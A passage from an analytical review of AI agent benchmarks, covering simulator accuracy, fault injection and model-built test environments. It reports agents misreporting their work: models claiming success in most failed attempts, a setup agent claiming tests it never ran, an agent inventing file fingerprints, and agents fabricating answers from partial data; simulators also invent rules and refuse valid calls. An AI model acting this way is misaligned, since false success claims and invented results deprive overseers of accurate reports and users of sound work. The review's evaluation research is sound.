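Hu and colleagues describe three tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 passed when the simulator was Gemini 3 Flash and failed when it was GPT-5.2. They say the agent's strategy was correct each time and attribute the failures to the simulator, but the records they print only partly support this.

In a simulated emergency department, the agent had to discharge a patient from Exam Room 2, move a patient with suspected sepsis into that room and start treatment. GPT-5.2, acting as the simulator, invented two empty rooms, and the agent put the patient with suspected sepsis in one of them. The simulator was clearly wrong to add the rooms, but the agent also disregarded the instruction to use Exam Room 2. When Gemini 3 Flash was the simulator, there was no spare room for the agent to choose.

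In the second task, the agent had to assign an urgent support ticket to a database specialist in a North American time zone. The right person was Raj_NYC, a member of the Tier 2 support staff. With GPT-5.2 as the simulator, the roster omitted him, so the agent assigned the ticket to a manager. Hu and colleagues attribute the omission to the simulator. But the printed record shows that the agent had requested staff at Tier 3 or above, whereas it had requested Tier 2 or above when Gemini 3 Flash was the simulator. Unless the record contains a misprint, GPT-5.2 was right to leave him out.

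The third task was to authorise the return of a damaged product containing a lithium battery. The order details gave a delivery date in November 2023 and a 30-day return window. GPT-5.2 assumed the current year was 2026 and refused the refund because the window had expired. Hu and colleagues call this an invented business rule, since the task did not ask for a date check. But the order details included the window under both simulators, and a real shop might well refuse a return more than two years late. Stating the current date in the configuration would have removed the ambiguity.

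Only the invented rooms are a clear simulator error, and even there the agent contributed to the failure. Three cases also can't explain a drop of 38.7 percentage points, or about 148 tasks per agent. Some of those failures probably come from GPT-5.2's mistakes, and others from gaps in the tasks that Gemini 3 Flash happened to fill conveniently.

### Whether simulators favour their makers' agents

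A simulator might help agents from its own maker, for example by returning information in a style they are used to. The OccuBench results show little sign of this:

- Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.4 points above the average under Google's simulator and 5.2 above it under Alibaba's.
- Qwen 3.5 Plus scored 2.0 points above the average under Gemini 3 Flash, but 1.6 below it when it was also the simulator.
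- GPT-5.2 scored 13.1 points above the average under itself, compared with 11.7 under Gemini 3 Flash and 10.9 under Qwen 3.5 Plus.

Only GPT-5.2 had its largest lead under its own maker's simulator, and the difference is small enough to be chance. With one agent per maker, the experiment can't rule out a bias of a few points. In *EIBench*, each simulator scored its own model higher than the other simulator did. The risk of bias may be greater there because the simulators also do the scoring, while OccuBench leaves it to a verifier.

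### Predicting what an action changes

To find out how accurate a simulator is, researchers need to know the right answer. Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *EnvSimBench*, get it by running code. Their benchmark has 400 samples from 167 small software environments. In each sample, a model receives the current state, a tool call and the code that carries out the call. It then predicts the message that the tool returns and every change to the state. Here are the shares of samples in which the predicted state was exactly right:

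| Model | No change | 1–2 changes | 3–6 changes | 7–12 changes | Any change | Any change, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 22% | 8.5% | 4% | 10.0% | 19.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 100% | 46% | 17% | 24% | 23.0% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 40% | 17.5% | 26% | 22.7% | 22.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 48% | 17.5% | 18% | 22.7% | 24.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 40% | 12% | 16% | 17.3% | 19.7% |
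| MiniMax M2.7 | 99% | 50% | 16% | 22% | 22.7% | 22.3% |
| GLM-5 | 100% | 44% | 14% | 28% | 21.3% | 22.0% |

The models were almost perfect when nothing changed and mostly wrong when several fields changed. Reasoning nearly doubled DeepSeek V3.2's score on state changes but made little difference to the other models' scores. Most models did slightly better with 7–12 changes than with 3–6, because some of the largest changes are repetitive, such as blocking ten consecutive dates in a booking calendar. On a larger set, with 100 samples for each number of changes, the models got 53–81% right with one change and 1–6% with five.

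Some of the errors resemble those Hu and colleagues attribute to GPT-5.2. DeepSeek V3.2 refused to mark a task as completed because it was "already completed", although the state it had just received listed the task as in progress. Four models rejected a call to add three valid wildlife sightings, and three of the four models objected to ordinary latitudes such as 38.75. The code the models were given contained no such rules.

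An agent would often have no way of noticing a wrong prediction. For four of the seven models, at least half of the wrong predictions with three or more changes came with exactly the right message.

These figures don't show how often OccuBench's simulator goes wrong, partly because exact matching is strict. One sample involves verifying a one-time password, which changes five fields. Qwen 3.5 identified all five, but its timestamp was 34 seconds off, so the prediction counted as wrong. No model could have known exactly when the program ran. (Ordinary software has a similar problem. Chen cites a report that time-dependent responses can change when τ²-bench replays an attempt.) OccuBench has no real program to match, so any plausible timestamp is usually good enough.

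However, strict marking explains only part of the result. In the six models for which Liu and colleagues give a breakdown, 23–28% of the failures with three or more changes include values that depend on the time of the run. Counting those failures as correct would still leave each model wrong more than half the time.

In other ways, EnvSimBench is easier than OccuBench. It gives the simulator the correct state before every call and code that is more precise than a written description of a workplace. OccuBench's simulator has to work out the state from the conversation. Gemini 3 Flash was not among the seven models tested, so its error rate in OccuBench could be higher or lower than any of theirs.

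### How errors add up over a task

Even a low error rate matters when a task involves many calls. If each call has a probability e of a simulator error, independently of the others, the chance of at least one error in n calls is:

1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

OccuBench averages about 16 calls per task. If each call had an independent 1% chance of an error, about 15% of attempts would contain at least one. At 5% per call, about 56% would.

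Many simulator errors don't change the verdict. The simulator used different amounts of battery charge for the same delivery trip, but both figures led to the right verdict. A wrong value also does no harm if the agent never looks at it and the rubric doesn't mention it. If one error in ten changes the verdict, a 5% error rate per call affects the verdict in 7.7% of attempts, compared with 56% if every error changes it. Keeping that share below 5% would require fewer than one call in 300 to contain an error that changes the verdict.

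The errors are unlikely to be independent, though. Once an invented room is in the conversation, later responses will probably treat it as real. Errors may also cluster in tasks with complicated rules, which would make some industries' scores much less reliable than others'.

Simulator errors may lower the scores of careful agents more than those of careless ones, because careful agents make more calls. Suppose that 1% of calls produce an error that turns a pass into a failure. An agent that makes 10 calls would avoid such errors in 90% of its attempts, and one that makes 20 calls in only 82%. The extra water test made the difference between passing and failing the fish farm task, so it would be unfortunate if the simulator penalised agents for extra checks.

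### Comparisons with a real workplace system

The most direct evidence from workplace software concerns ServiceNow, a platform companies use to manage IT support, equipment and other internal services. It offers a free developer version and logs changes to its database, so researchers can compare a model's predictions with the actual changes. *World of Workflows* (Gupta, Li and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison on a system with more than 4,000 business rules and 55 automatic workflows.

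The leading models tested predicted less than 30% of the changes correctly. They tended to predict the obvious change and miss its side effects. In one example, a single update led to 88 recorded changes across four tables.

Side effects can undo work that looks successful. In an example from the study, assigning too many pieces of equipment to an employee lowers the employee's clearance level. A second workflow then removes any equipment that requires a higher clearance, but the agent sees only that its own action succeeded.

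Gupta and colleagues also had four agents attempt 50 tasks in the real system. With ordinary tool responses, the agents achieved the goal in 22–38% of tasks, but achieved it without breaking a constraint in only 2–8%. A simulator that left out the hidden workflows could not have produced many of these violations, so its scores might have been closer to 22–38% than to 2–8%.

In *Do Enterprise Systems Need Learned World Models?*, Nair, Bechard and colleagues (2026) tested whether models predict a system's changes better when they have the rules. They set up fictional companies on the live ServiceNow platform and scored each prediction by dividing the number of changes in both the predicted and the real list by the number in either list. If the system makes four changes and a model predicts four, three of them correctly, the score is 3/5, or 60%.

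Without the business rules, four leading models scored 10–11%. With the relevant rules in the prompt, they scored 38–42%. This measure gives partial credit, so the low scores are not just a result of all-or-nothing marking. The scores with rules are the fairer comparison for OccuBench, because its simulator gets a configuration that describes how the workplace operates. OccuBench's workplaces are also much simpler than a ServiceNow installation. But even a simulator that follows its configuration perfectly can't supply a hospital rule that the configuration leaves out.

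Researchers who have accounts on a real system can build a simulation from its responses. For *MCP-Persona*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) sent valid and deliberately invalid calls to 12 real services, including Slack and the office suite Lark. A language model then wrote programs that reproduce the services' responses and store their state. The researchers report that these programs predict the real services' behaviour very accurately. The method suits office software, but researchers can't send thousands of test calls to a working hospital's patient record system or a customs office's declaration system.

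### Reducing simulator errors

One remedy is to store the state explicitly, so that the simulator doesn't have to reconstruct it from the conversation. This should help with forgetting, but the models in EnvSimBench had the correct state and still got most changes to it wrong. Trace2Env's state-keeping program improved results only slightly in single-step tests.

Explicit state may work better when code also enforces rules. *Gecko* (Zhang, Li et al., 2026) checks each tool call with code and a language model, generates a response, and then updates a written summary of the state. The code caught every formal error, such as a missing argument, but the language models caught only 63–71% of errors in meaning, such as giving a company's name to a tool that needs its stock ticker. This suggests that a simulated workplace should enforce as many of its rules as possible in code.

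Zhang and colleagues also measured how much simulation interferes with a model judge's ability to tell whether an attempt succeeded. The judge recognised 96.7% of successful attempts when it saw responses from real tools and 91.3% when it saw simulated ones. It recognised 87.5% of failures in both cases. The loss is modest, but the tasks came from a general test of tool use rather than a particular profession. Gecko worked substantially worse when all of its functions were combined in a single prompt.

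Training a model specifically to simulate environments has brought limited gains. Liu and colleagues trained a small model that predicted the state correctly in 45.3% of their samples, compared with 42.3% for the best large model without reasoning. The small model is far cheaper to run, but it was right on only 2% of samples with five changes and 8% of those with six. They also used it to generate new environments, and 204 passed a quality filter, compared with 191 with the original models. They acknowledge that the filter overlaps with the training data, so this evidence is partly circular.

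A trained simulator may also fail in workplaces unlike those it learned from. Nair and colleagues trained two models that scored 82% and 92% on configurations similar to their training data, but only about 40% on new ones. OccuBench has 100 scenarios, and the fields that most need a simulator have the least data for training one.

Looking up the rules seems more promising. When Nair and colleagues let the four leading models query the live system for its rules before predicting, their scores rose from 10–11% to 30–32%. A pharmacy simulator can't query a real pharmacy's software, but its designers could give it the published regulations and have a pharmacist check the configuration.

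Finally, Hu and colleagues advise researchers who switch simulators to recheck that the tasks are solvable. One could run each solution plan several times with the new simulator and drop the tasks that no longer work. This would make the GPT-5.2 result much easier to interpret. If only half the tasks remained solvable, the average of 29.3% over all tasks would become 59% over the solvable ones. Hu and colleagues don't report scores after such a check.

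Checking solvability can't detect a simulator that is too lenient, because leniency makes tasks easier to solve. For that, researchers could run attempts that they know to be wrong. In one OccuBench task, DeepSeek V3.2 installed a hospital oxygen line before renewing an expired safety certificate and obtaining a hot work permit. The simulator let the work go ahead, so it was up to the verifier to catch the mistake. (The agent also never reopened the oxygen valve, which was a second reason for the attempt to fail.)

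## Testing agents when systems fail or return incomplete data

Workplace systems time out, lose records and return old data, but most benchmarks test agents only on systems that work. Hu and colleagues therefore ran nine models on OccuBench a second time, with the simulator deliberately introducing faults.

### How OccuBench adds faults

Hu and colleagues append rules to the simulator's instructions that tell it to answer some of the agent's calls wrongly. The tasks stay the same. There are four conditions:

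- **E0:** no faults.
- **E1:** visible errors, such as a timeout or a refused connection. The agent should try again.
- **E2:** silent faults. The response looks normal, but it lacks some fields, contains only the first one or two items of a list, or is out of date. The agent should notice this and ask again.
- **E3:** about half of each.

Severity depends on the number of fault events and the number of consecutive calls each event affects. Both are set to 2 by default, so up to four of the roughly 16 calls in a task go wrong. The faults are temporary, so an agent that keeps retrying should eventually get the right response.

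In one task with visible errors, the agent had to release two buses from maintenance holds and assign one of them to a new route. Claude Opus 4.6 ran into four errors, retried each time and completed the task. Kimi K2.5 gave up after its first error, having completed one of the four required actions.

Because a language model places the faults, two agents rarely face the same ones. The model may also omit faults, which would make agents look more robust than they are. Researchers who inject faults with a program can count them. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) found that in more than a quarter of trials, faults aimed at a particular tool never occurred, and excluded those trials. Hu and colleagues don't report how many faults their simulator delivered.

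### Results for nine models

The robustness score compares a model's worst result under faults with its result without them:

R = min(E1, E2, E3) / E0

| Model | R | E0: none | E1: visible | E2: silent | E3: mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.84 | 79.6% | 75.9% | 70.4% | 67.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.87 | 72.3% | 73.3% | 63.1% | 65.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.75 | 71.5% | 68.1% | 53.9% | 63.9% |
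| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 0.74 | 69.9% | 61.0% | 51.6% | 54.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.74 | 69.6% | 59.9% | 56.0% | 51.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.70 | 64.4% | 62.8% | 45.0% | 52.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.63 | 64.1% | 50.0% | 40.6% | 40.1% |
| GLM-5 | 0.76 | 62.6% | 59.4% | 52.6% | 47.4% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.87 | 53.9% | 52.9% | 47.1% | 46.9% |
| Average | 0.77 | 67.5% | 62.6% | 53.4% | 54.4% |

Kimi K2.5 lost the most, 24.0 points with mixed faults and 23.5 with silent ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came next, losing 19.4 points with silent faults.

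Hu and colleagues also varied the two settings with mixed faults:

| Fault events × calls affected by each | Most calls affected | Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen 3.5 Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 2 | 2 | 71.5% | 61.3% |
| 2 × 1 | 2 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 2 × 2 (default) | 4 | 63.9% | 54.2% |
| 4 × 2 | 8 | 60.2% | 49.7% |
| 2 × 4 | 8 | 57.9% | 49.2% |

The total number of affected calls seems to matter more than how they are grouped. When each event lasted longer, both models did slightly worse with up to eight affected calls but slightly better with up to two. Persistent faults can still greatly reduce accuracy. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) reports that a small model's accuracy fell from 47.7% after one timeout to 14.6% when the timeout recurred on retries.

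### A property valuation with 13 units missing

In one task with silent faults, the agent has to decide whether a block of 15 flats earns enough to satisfy its lender. A covenant in the loan agreement requires a debt-cover ratio of at least 1.20, meaning the property's yearly income after running costs must be at least 1.20 times its yearly loan payments.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 both requested the rent records and received only two units. Another response had shown both models that there were 15, and both repeated the request. Claude Opus 4.6 then received the full list, which showed three groups of five units at different rents, with one group paying a surcharge that would end in four months. Kimi K2.5 received the same two units and went on to "assume all 15 units follow the same pattern".

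Both agents' ratios imply loan payments of about $210,000 a year, so the property needs an income of about $252,000:

- Claude Opus 4.6 calculated an income of $250,000. The ratio is 250,000 / 210,000 = 1.19, and the property narrowly fails.
- Kimi K2.5 calculated rents of 15 × $2,800 × 12 = $504,000 and an income of $362,000. The ratio is 362,000 / 210,000 = 1.72, and the property appears to pass easily.

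Hu and colleagues say Kimi K2.5 accepted incomplete data here, which is only partly fair. It detected the problem and retried, as Claude Opus 4.6 did, but the fault in its run lasted one request longer. Its mistake was extrapolating from two flats. A third request should have returned the full list, and a careful analyst who still couldn't get the records would have told the lender that 13 units were missing.

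Both agents could spot the gap because they had seen the total. Some silent faults leave no such clue. If the simulator returns an old address for a customer and nothing contradicts it, even a careful agent will probably use it. He, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SSCBench*, argue that researchers should check whether contrary evidence reached the agent before it used the false information. In one of their tests, a tool reports that it has changed a flight booking when it hasn't, and the agent can discover this only by looking up the booking again. Across all their tests, there were 44 runs in which the agent relied on false information and contrary evidence appeared at some point. The evidence came in time in only 17 of them. OccuBench's silent-fault score doesn't separate failures caused by carelessness from failures caused by faults the agent had no way to detect.

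### Whether silent faults are the hardest

All nine models scored 3.9 to 17.8 points lower with silent faults than with visible errors. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, and experiments in other test environments help explain it.

In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) injected faults into real files and databases for which they knew the correct answers. In one experiment that varied only the content of the faulty response, agents gave a false answer in 35.2% of runs when they received part of the data, compared with 16.0% when the tool reported the data as unavailable. One agent received half of the rows, added them up, and reported revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. When a call returned partial or garbled data, agents repeated it at most once in 91% of runs. One repeat may not be enough in OccuBench, where a fault affects two calls by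 default.

Kraishan measured whether agents noticed the fault. Agents treated the response as a problem in 91.3% of trials with a visible error and 58.8% of trials with a plausible but wrong value. They also did so in 26.8% of cases where nothing was wrong, so some of the 58.8% may be false alarms.

The effect of a silent fault on the completion rate depends on where the fault occurs. In Kraishan's trials, wrong values had no clear effect on the final state of the system, partly because an agent that misreads a value may report it without changing any records. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, found far larger effects than those measured with OccuBench. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 71.3% of their tasks without faults, 59.8% with a temporary visible error and only 6.8% with a temporary silent one. Their program gives every model the same faulty response, in a tool the agent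 uses on the way to the solution, while OccuBench's simulator may place a fault in a call that hardly matters.

It isn't clear how much it helps to warn agents about failures. When Zhu and colleagues told agents to expect them, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score with temporary silent faults rose from 6.8% to 43.3%, but MiniMax M2.7's stayed at about 9%. Kraishan asked two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 to check every result, and they detected no more silent faults than before. Kaynar and colleagues told agents never to invent values, but this didn't reduce false answers based on partial data, presumably because an agent doesn't apply the instruction if it hasn't detected that data is missing.

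Hu and colleagues also claim that silent faults are harder than mixed ones, but their evidence is weak. The averages differ by one point, and only four of the nine models did worse with silent faults. The difference comes from the two Claude models, which did 10.0 and 7.9 points better with mixed faults. Without them, the average score would be 1.3 points lower with mixed faults than with silent ones.

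They suggest the result arises because the visible errors in the mixture partly make up for the silent faults. If each kind of fault did half its usual damage, the average with mixed faults would be halfway between the other two, at 58.0%. The actual figure is 54.4%, and eight of the nine models fell below their own halfway point, so mixed faults did more damage than the separate effects of the two kinds would suggest.

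Some of these differences are probably noise. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored one point higher with visible errors than without faults, a difference of about four of the 382 tasks, and timeouts are unlikely to have improved its performance. On a test of this size, a completion rate near 70% has a standard error of about 2.3 points, and agents vary a lot between runs. Kraishan found that two runs of the same model on the same task without faults ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. In *AgentNoiseBench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) repeated their runs and reported standard deviations. When they added faults to the tools in τ²-bench, GPT-5.2's completion rate fell from 81% to 61%, with standard deviations of 4 and 3 points, so that drop is clearly real. Hu and colleagues do not report standard deviations.

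### What the robustness score rewards

A weak model can have a high R, because R measures only the share of its ability that a model keeps when faults occur. MiniMax M2.7 ties for first place at 0.87, although it completes only 46.9% of tasks with mixed faults. GPT-5.2 has a lower R of 0.84 but completes 67.0% of those tasks, and it beats every other model under all three kinds of fault. Completion rates under faults are therefore a better guide than R for choosing an agent for an unreliable system.

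Taking the minimum of three results also lowers the score. Suppose faults had no effect on a model that completes 67.5% of tasks, and its results varied between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points. The lowest of three results would average about 65.8%, giving an R of about 0.975 instead of 1. This bias is small, but much larger than the 0.003 that separates Gemini 3.1 Pro from MiniMax M2.7 before rounding.

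R also doesn't distinguish between kinds of failure. In the property task, an agent that reported the missing units and stopped would fail, just like one that wrongly told the lender that the property had passed, although the lender would much prefer the first. Kaynar and colleagues count these outcomes separately. In their tests, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 reached the correct answer about equally often, in 67.6% and 62.9% of runs with faults, but DeepSeek-V4 gave a false answer in 5.5% of runs, compared with 19.0% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

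### Misleading records in AutomationBench

An agent can, in principle, overcome every fault in OccuBench by repeating its request. That doesn't help when the records themselves are wrong, as with an old price list that nobody deleted. Shepard and Salimans (2026) test agents on problems of this kind in *AutomationBench*. They work at Zapier, a company that connects business applications, and based the tasks on its customers' workflows. The benchmark has 600 public tasks and a similar number of private ones in sales, marketing, operations, support, finance and human resources. The 47 simulated applications run as ordinary code, so every agent starts with the same misleading records.

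Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* includes a task in which the agent has to mark a deal with Meridian Corp as won and notify the right team. It can go wrong in several places:

- Three companies called Meridian have a deal with the same name.
- The spreadsheet lists two exchange rates. The newer one gives €120,000 × 1.30 = $156,000, and the older one would give $132,000.
- An old entry puts the customer in the mid-market tier and a newer one in the enterprise tier, which a different team handles.
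- The rules for whom to notify are in an email that the prompt doesn't point to.
- The customer's parent company has an urgent support case, so a second team needs to know too.

A program then checks the final records and sent messages. The agent fails if it leaves something out or notifies a team it shouldn't.

When the benchmark came out in April 2026, the best model completed 9.9% of the private tasks. Top scores on Zapier's current leaderboard range from 43% in human resources to 68% in marketing and operations. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, gives partial credit on its *AutomationBench-AA* for each objective that an agent completes without breaking a rule. The leading model scored 48.6% in July (Artificial Analysis, 2026), and Gemini 4 Neon now scores 79.3%. It completes 94% of objectives when rule violations don't count against it, so it now loses more credit for breaking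 rules than for leaving work undone.

The early models often didn't detect their own failures. Shepard and Salimans found that Claude Opus 4.7 claimed success in 72% of its failures and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 91%. Many agents processed only part of a list and then reported that they had finished.

AutomationBench doesn't measure how much of the difficulty comes from the misleading records, because it has no version of the same tasks without them. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 97% on a separate set of simple tasks and 1.5% on the benchmark itself, but the benchmark's tasks are also longer and have more rules. Finding the right tools adds to the difficulty too. When Shepard and Salimans gave Gemini 3.1 Pro only the tools it needed, its score rose from 9.6% to 14.3%.

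A single outdated record may no longer be much of an obstacle for agents. In *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026), 19 models had to choose a restaurant when an old listing showed one restaurant as open but a newer email said it was closed for a private event. The agents chose the right restaurant in 828 of 846 attempts. Only 220 attempts passed every check, mostly because the agents didn't name the files their choice depended on.

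## Building environments that run as software

AutomationBench can give every agent the same misleading records because its applications are ordinary programs. Writing such programs, or installing existing ones and filling them with data, takes people a long time, so several teams now have language models do it. The resulting environments keep their state in files or a database that researchers can inspect, and the same action on the same state normally has the same result.

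### Turning existing software into a test environment

Aggarwal and colleagues built Gym-Anything on the idea that an agent can set up a test environment. A coding agent can write the scripts that install and configure a program, then check the result by opening the program and looking at the screen.

For earlier desktop benchmarks, researchers mostly set up a virtual machine by hand and saved a copy. Changing anything in such a copy means repeating the manual work. Gym-Anything uses three scripts instead, which run in order:

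1. The install script installs the program and whatever it depends on.
2. The configure script adds realistic data and settings.
3. The task script creates the starting state for one task.

All tasks for a program share the first two scripts. The system saves the machine's state after each stage, so a new task doesn't require a new installation.

The creation agent, which runs on Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, writes the scripts. It looks up how to configure the program, searches for real data (such as public medical scans for a radiology program) and studies environments that earlier agents built. It then launches the program, takes screenshots and fixes what went wrong. Without further prompting, it often stopped too early, leaving programs on the setup screen, filling them with placeholder data or claiming to have tested things it hadn't. So whenever it stops, the system tells it to reread the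 guidelines and complete what it skipped. The agent must also supply screenshots and logs as evidence.

A second agent, the audit agent, has the same tools but is instructed to find faults. It examines the screenshots, logs and scripts, runs the program if necessary, and sends the creation agent a list of problems. In a test on 10 programs, audits by a different model found an average of 2.1 more problems per environment than audits by the model that built the environment, though both found all the critical ones. In the laboratory system OpenELIS, the model auditing its own work accepted the patient data as realistic. The other model read the script and found the data written directly into it, despite comments citing the World Health Organization and the US Centers for Disease Control.

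The agents also share a folder of notes. One agent found that a web platform with several services needed time to start before its interface would load, and later agents working on similar platforms waited by default. Another agent condenses the notes from time to time so they don't get too long to be useful.

For each program, an agent then writes five seed tasks and tries them out in the running software. A cheaper model, Gemini 3 Pro, uses these as examples to write 75 more without running the software. The system launches each new task, and a model checks whether the opening screen fits the instruction. In a test on 10 programs, 88.9% of the tasks written from seeds started correctly, compared with 55.2% of those written without seeds. The tasks written without seeds also tended to demonstrate a program's features instead of resembling professional work.

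The resulting collection, CUA-World, has 200 applications and 12,103 tasks. The filters removed roughly a quarter of the initial set of about 16,000 tasks. The collection covers all 22 major occupational groups, though a group can count as covered even when the tasks represent very little of its work.

### A verifier with access to the answers

Suppose a task asks the agent to find a tumour in a scan from a public dataset that also records the tumour's location. The agent is given only the scan, while the verifier, a model that can read images, is also given the recorded location. Without that location, the verifier would have to find the tumour itself and might make the same mistake as the agent.

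A coding agent collects such hidden facts from the setup scripts and sometimes from the web. A model then uses them to write a checklist, and the score for an attempt is:

V(τ) = Σ wᵢ × VLM(τ, cᵢ, I)

Here τ is the trajectory, cᵢ is one item on the checklist, wᵢ is the number of points for that item, and I is the set of hidden facts. The verifier, VLM, returns 1 if the agent completed the item and 0 if it didn't. In one task, the agent has to add up an operator's flight time for October 2023. The hidden facts list two flights, of 45 and 90 minutes, and allow any answer from 133 to 137 minutes. An agent that opens the right records but reports 90 minutes gets partial credit, but it doesn't pass because passing requires every point.

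A separate checklist covers shortcuts, and an attempt that fails any item scores zero. In a digital forensics task, an agent followed the right procedure but invented the file fingerprints in its report instead of copying them from the program. The shortcut checks flagged 21 high-scoring attempts in about 3,000, and 15 of the flags were correct.

Aggarwal and colleagues compared three kinds of verifier with human judgements of 60 attempts. The checklist agreed with the humans on 93.3% of attempts, and a model that gave a single verdict agreed on 81.7%. Model-written checking programs agreed on only 43.3%, mostly because they misread the files the agents produced. All 60 attempts came from Gemini 3 Flash, which was also the default verifier, so the comparison doesn't show whether the checklist is equally accurate for other agents.

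The hidden facts can also be slightly wrong. In a task about a planet passing in front of its star, they list the planet's radius as about 1.79 times Jupiter's, but the formula next to that figure gives about 1.84. A 3% difference probably wouldn't matter with noisy telescope images, but the same kind of mistake could matter in a financial task.

### Results on the long tasks

CUA-World includes a set of 200 long tasks, one per application. An agent wrote them by studying where other agents had failed and designing harder tasks. The table gives pass rates at publication in April 2026.

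| Agent | At most 500 steps and $5 | At most 2,000 steps, no cost limit |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7.5% | 11.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.0% | Not tested |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.5% | Not tested |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.0% | 27.5% |

The cost limit changed which agent did best. GPT-5.4 used up its $5 within about 100 steps and finished last, but without the limit it was easily the best, at about $18 per attempt. These models are no longer the strongest available, so 27.5% is a poor guide to what agents can do now.

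In Gemini 3 Flash's failed attempts, 78% of steps repeated actions that had had no effect, compared with 39% in its successful ones. When a second model reviewed Gemini 3 Flash's work and pointed out what was missing, the pass rate rose from 11.5% to 14.0%, which is only five more tasks.

Gemini 3 Flash passed 25.6% of the shorter, ordinary test tasks in general software and 19.9% of those in specialised software. One might expect a larger gap if professional knowledge were the main obstacle. Much of the agent's effort went into finding the right menus and buttons. CUA-World therefore tests the ability to operate a program through its screen, which OccuBench leaves out, but a low score doesn't show that an agent would make bad professional decisions.

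Aggarwal and colleagues checked by hand that all 200 long tasks load correctly and make sense, but did not solve them and can't guarantee that every task has a solution. Impossible tasks may be fairly common in this set, because the agent that wrote the tasks was looking for ones that other agents would fail.

### Writing a substitute for a business system

Gym-Anything needs an existing program that can run in a sandbox. When there isn't one, a language model can write a small program that does the same job. *EnvScaler* (Song, Chang and colleagues, 2026) starts from existing collections of tasks for agents. A model keeps the tasks that depend on stored records, such as cancelling an order, and works out what kind of system each would need. It then plans the system's data, rules and tools, and turns the plan into a Python class that stores the data and has one function for each tool. The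 average environment has 19 tools.

Two more agents test the result. The first sees the current state but not the code, and calls the tools, sometimes with requests that should fail, such as deleting a file that doesn't exist. The second reads the code, the response and the change in state, and judges whether the tool behaved properly. An environment passes if at least 85% of 100 such calls are judged correct, and 191 of 266 environments passed. Most of the faults in the failed calls were ordinary programming errors, and the next most common was inconsistent handling of the state.

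An environment that barely passes may mishandle 15 calls in 100. That is a high error rate for a benchmark, although the test includes more deliberately bad requests than a normal attempt would. *Agent-World* (2026), which describes a collection of 1,978 environments, uses a lower threshold and keeps a tool if it passes more than half of its tests.

EnvScaler builds an environment for about $1.02 in model fees, three-quarters of it for testing, or about $1.43 including the cost of rejected environments. Each scenario adds 6 cents, so an average environment in this collection, with 37 scenarios, costs less than $4. Builders quoted around $300,000 for a high-quality copy of a complex commercial product. These are very different products, but at $4 per environment, a team could afford to have an expert spend a day correcting the result.

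*AGENTMERCURY* (Jeong and Yoon, 2026) begins with a business scenario instead of a task. A model generates a company from a short description, along with the services it uses, their data and tools, and rules that connect the services. The collection has 4,783 environments in 14 industries, and 4,326 of them supply 43,300 training tasks.

Jeong and Yoon tested how often models can write a valid environment by giving several of them 30 new business descriptions and running 12 structural checks on each result. Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro each passed all the checks for 25 descriptions, and GPT-5.4 did so for 20. In all ten of GPT-5.4's failures, a rule that should have connected two services, such as billing and support, seems to have had both ends in the same service. A small Qwen model went from one success to 25 after training on records of how earlier environments had been built.

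The environments are less varied than one might expect from their number. Customer-relationship software is the main system in over half of the tasks. Every environment has the same ten basic tools for employee records, email and Slack, plus four tools for searching, listing, reading and updating each further type of record. The environments for a shipping company and a medical supplier may therefore differ mainly in the names of their records. In addition, 8.3% of the tasks have a near-duplicate.

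### Checking a final database state

AgentMercury's programmatic checks take three forms: a record exists, a field has a certain value, or a field does not have a certain value. Suppose a customer has received two invoices for one order. The agent has to cancel the duplicate, INV-20, leave the original, INV-19, in place, and open a ticket so that the finance team can look into the cause. After the attempt, a program reads the database and runs three checks:

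| Check | Agent A: does as asked | Agent B: cancels both invoices | Agent C: also cancels another customer's invoice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status of INV-20 is "cancelled" | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Status of INV-19 is not "cancelled" | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| A finance ticket about INV-20 exists | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Score | 3/3 | 2/3 | 3/3 |

EnvScaler also scores an agent by the share of checks it passes. That suits training, where partial credit helps a model learn, but a benchmark should probably fail Agent B outright.

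Agent C did real damage, but it is harder to catch because no check covers the other customer's invoice. τ-bench would catch this, because it compares the whole database with the correct end state. But a whole-database comparison also fails an agent that words the ticket differently, unless the comparison ignores that field. One solution is to keep the separate checks and add another that fails the attempt if any unrelated record has changed.

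Model-written checking programs performed poorly in Gym-Anything, which is a reason for caution, but the risk is probably lower here. Those programs had to read files from many different applications, while a model that has just designed a database can write checks using the exact field names it chose.

### Tasks that span several systems

Real work often involves several systems, and environments that models generate separately tend to contradict one another. For example, a booking system and a map might give different addresses for the same hotel. *CrossEnv* (Yu, Lan and colleagues, 2026) connects environments through the kinds of things they share, such as people and cities. In one task, the agent must book a flight and a hotel, then reserve a restaurant that fits the arrival time, the hotel's location and the traveller's preferences.

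The method picks a combination of tools that makes sense as one job, then corrects the records so that all the systems agree. It runs a reference solution, writes checks based on the results, and tests those checks on attempts with missing steps or wrong values. It keeps a task only if the reference solution works again after a reset and at least two of five attempts by an agent succeed. A task that the agent completes one time in ten would meet the second condition only about 8% of the time, so the method discards most of the hard tasks.

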